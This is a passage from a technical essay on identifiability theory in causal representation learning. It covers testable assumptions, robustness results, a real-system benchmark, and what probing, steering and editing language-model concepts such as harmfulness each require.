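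Google DeepMind describes a project in which every training example contained a misleading cue, and the task was to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. Identifiability theory explains why the data alone could not solve this problem, since the cue was never absent. The researchers succeeded by removing the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts, but they needed information from outside the training data to know which parts to remove.

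### Which assumptions can researchers check?

Researchers can test parts of most assumptions on a language model, but some doubt always remains.

| Assumption | Possible check | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The mixing map is linear | Compare the effect of changing two concepts together with the sum of their separate effects | Larger changes, and concepts that nobody has edited |
| The map is the same in every context | Estimate the same concept's column in several contexts | New contexts, and whether the map or the pairs differ |
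| The concepts vary enough | Look for labels that always agree, or variances that change by the same factor | Unlabelled concepts that always change together |
| Concept values are continuous | See whether activation differences come in only a few sizes | Whether a spread of sizes comes from the concept or from something else |
| The number of concepts is known | Count the directions in which pairs differ | Which small differences are noise |
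| The human name refers to one concept | Find the direction using several kinds of contrast | Whether a disagreement comes from the name or from the contrasts |

Linearity is the easiest assumption to test. In the two-concept example, raising harmfulness and alarming vocabulary by one unit each should move the activations by (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). If the result is (2, 1.5), either the map is not linear or the edits changed something else.

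Checking that the map stays the same is harder, and two environments may not reveal a violation. Suppose that the two concepts are independent with variance 1 on each of two websites, but that vocabulary moves the activations by (1, 2) on the second site instead of (1, 1), perhaps because people there write in another language. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) on the first site, and (2, 2) and (2, 4) on the second.

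The earlier eigenvector calculation then gives columns in the directions (1, 2.62) and (1, 0.38). Neither matches the true direction of any concept on either site, but together they reproduce both covariance matrices exactly. Some fixed linear map with independent concepts can always fit any two invertible covariance matrices in this way.

We can test the assumption with a third website. If the assumption holds, comparing the third website with the first gives the same columns as comparing the second with the first. With n concepts, three covariance matrices have n(n − 1)/2 more distinct entries than the model has unknowns, so ten concepts give 45 checks. If the checks fail, either the map has changed or the concepts are not independent, but we can't tell which.

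Variation is partly a matter of degree. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) reports tests on synthetic images with four hidden variables, in which the MCC rose from 0.33 with one intervention per variable to 0.72 with three and 0.88 with five. The reconstruction error was identical each time, because the method used the interventions only after training the network that reconstructs the images. A researcher who did not know the variables' true values therefore could not have told from that error that the MCC was low.

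Whether a concept is continuous can depend on how we define it. Refusal is binary if we record whether a model refuses or complies in a given reply, but continuous if we measure its probability of refusing. Counting concepts also involves judgement. If pairs vary three concepts, their activation differences should span three directions, but real differences will have small components in many others. Two concepts that always change in proportion will also look like one.

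Whether a word such as "honesty" refers to a single concept is partly a question about language. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, one set of contrasting texts may not distinguish honesty from formality, so either name could fit the same feature. They recommend testing with several sets. But more data will not settle a disagreement among researchers about whether a true answer that defies the prompt is a lie.

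Joshi and colleagues treat two descriptions of a model's concepts as equivalent if no interaction available to the researcher can distinguish them. This avoids assuming that the model contains one true set of concepts, which nobody can check. But it also weakens the guarantee, because attackers may interact with the model in ways that the researchers did not try.

### When the assumptions are nearly true

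These assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly, so a guarantee is useful only if it still holds when they are slightly violated. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that some guarantees fail under small violations.

Suppose two independent Gaussian concepts form a round cloud of points. If we rotate each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, we scramble the concepts, but the cloud looks exactly the same. An existing theorem excludes such twists by assuming that the mixing map is piecewise linear, or made of linear pieces joined together. However, a piecewise linear map can approximate a twist as closely as we like. The theorem implies that we can distinguish this approximation from no twist in principle, but the two produce almost identical data.

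Buchholz and Schölkopf started a neural network at the correct twisted map, and training still moved it to a simple rotation of the data. They say the same weakness affects theorems about polynomial maps, the kind Zhang and colleagues assume in their work on soft interventions.

Other guarantees weaken gradually as the data depart from their assumptions. Suppose that the activations are h = Ac + ηg(c), where g is a nonlinear function and the small number η sets its strength. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that if the concepts are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian, independent component analysis has a solution with an MCC of at least 1 − Cη², where C does not depend on η. The loss is quadratic because the nonlinear part tilts the recovered directions by an angle roughly proportional to η, and the correlation falls with the square of a small angle.

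If C were 4, for example, the guaranteed MCC would be 0.96 for η = 0.1 and 0.99 for η = 0.05. But C depends on the mixing matrix and the distribution of the concepts, so nobody knows its value for a language model. The proof also does not guarantee that training will find this solution instead of another, and it does not cover harmfulness and alarming vocabulary if the two are correlated.

*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) allows a different violation of the assumptions. Some theorems divide each observation into three parts and assume that the parts are independent once we know the hidden variables. This can fail in chest X-rays, because how deeply the patient breathed in affects several regions of the image, even among patients with the same disease.

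If this extra dependence is small enough, Li and colleagues can still separate the hidden variables, as a group, from the noise. For larger violations, their bound on the error grows in proportion to the violation, so a researcher would have to estimate the violation to use it. The bound applies only to the group, and they leave approximate recovery of individual variables to future work.

Training is also imperfect, and a theorem that assumes perfect prediction may not hold for a model that predicts almost perfectly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) studies a family of models that includes next-token language models. It proves that two such models can have dissimilar representations even when their output probabilities are almost the same, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also defines a stricter distance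 between output distributions, for which closeness does imply similar representations.

Most identifiability theorems also assume unlimited data. Lee and colleagues calculated bounds on how their method's error shrinks as the sample grows, and they know of only one other work in causal representation learning that does this.

### Tests on a real physical system

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead tested them on a real system, a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The hidden variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. They set all five, so they knew the correct values and could choose how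 the variables affected each other. A network trained on labelled images could recover all five, which shows that the images contained the necessary information.

They tested the method of Buchholz and colleagues, which learns by distinguishing each intervention's dataset from a baseline. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments, which consisted of one baseline and one intervention per variable. They also tested CITRIS, which uses sequences of images and knows which variable each intervention targets. To find the causes of any failures, they repeated the tests on images from a simulator without random noise.

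| Method and measure | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues: MCC | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Buchholz and colleagues: average errors in the causal graph | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS: average R² with the matching variable (1 is best) | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| CITRIS: highest R² with a wrong variable (0 is best) | 0.636 | 0.620 |

The method of Buchholz and colleagues worked fairly well in the simulation but failed on the real images. Gamella and colleagues conclude that it is very sensitive to noise in the mixing process. CITRIS failed on both the simulation and the real images, so camera noise can't be the main reason for its failure. Gamella and colleagues could not determine whether CITRIS's assumptions were wrong or its training had failed.

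A third method looked for variables that the images shared with the sensor readings. It recovered the colours of the light but not the angles of the filters, even though two of the sensors measured those angles almost directly. The part that processed the images had not learned to extract the angles.

The results for language models could be better or worse. A model's activations contain no camera noise, because the text and the weights determine them. But two equally harmful requests can differ in many other ways, and those differences are noise in a theory with only a few concepts. Language models also have far more than five concepts, and researchers can't set their values directly.

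Gamella and colleagues caution that success in the tunnel would not have shown that a method works elsewhere, and that only failure is truly informative. For broader tests, *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames from realistic simulations with known causal variables.

### What each use requires

How much these problems matter depends on how a developer wants to use the concept. By Joshi and colleagues' standard, classification can tolerate the most mixing, steering less, and editing the least.

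Suppose harmfulness consists of severity (s) and specificity (p), which measures how detailed the requested instructions are. The model also represents tone (t). The table shows what a developer could do with each of three sets of recovered features, assuming the model uses these concepts.

| Recovered features | Detect severe requests | Reduce harmfulness without changing tone | Change severity alone |
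|---|---|---|---|
| s + p, s − p, t + s | Yes, with suitable labels | No | No |
| s + p, s − p, t | Yes, with suitable labels | Yes | No |
| s, p, t | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, a classifier can compute severity by averaging the first two features. But if an operator lowers severity by one unit while keeping the third feature fixed, tone rises by one unit. In the middle row, the operator can remove both parts of harmfulness without changing tone by setting the first two features to zero. But lowering only the first feature by one unit lowers severity and specificity by half a unit each.

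A guarantee of recovery up to linear mixing adds very little for a classifier. If the mixing map is linear and invertible, the raw activations are already a linear mixture of the concepts, so a linear probe can use the activations directly. This may help explain why labelled probes outperformed SSAEs at recognising refusal and sycophancy.

A stronger guarantee is more valuable for steering, because a developer can learn from labels how to read a concept without learning how the activations change with it. Joshi and colleagues note that even then, identifying a feature does not prove that the model uses it. The developer still has to edit the feature and measure the effect.

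Editing has the strictest requirements. To change the city where a model places a museum without changing who it says founded the museum, a developer must separate two facts about the same subject. Buchholz and Schölkopf's approximate guarantee covers individual concepts, but only if they are independent, and a museum's location and founder are usually related.
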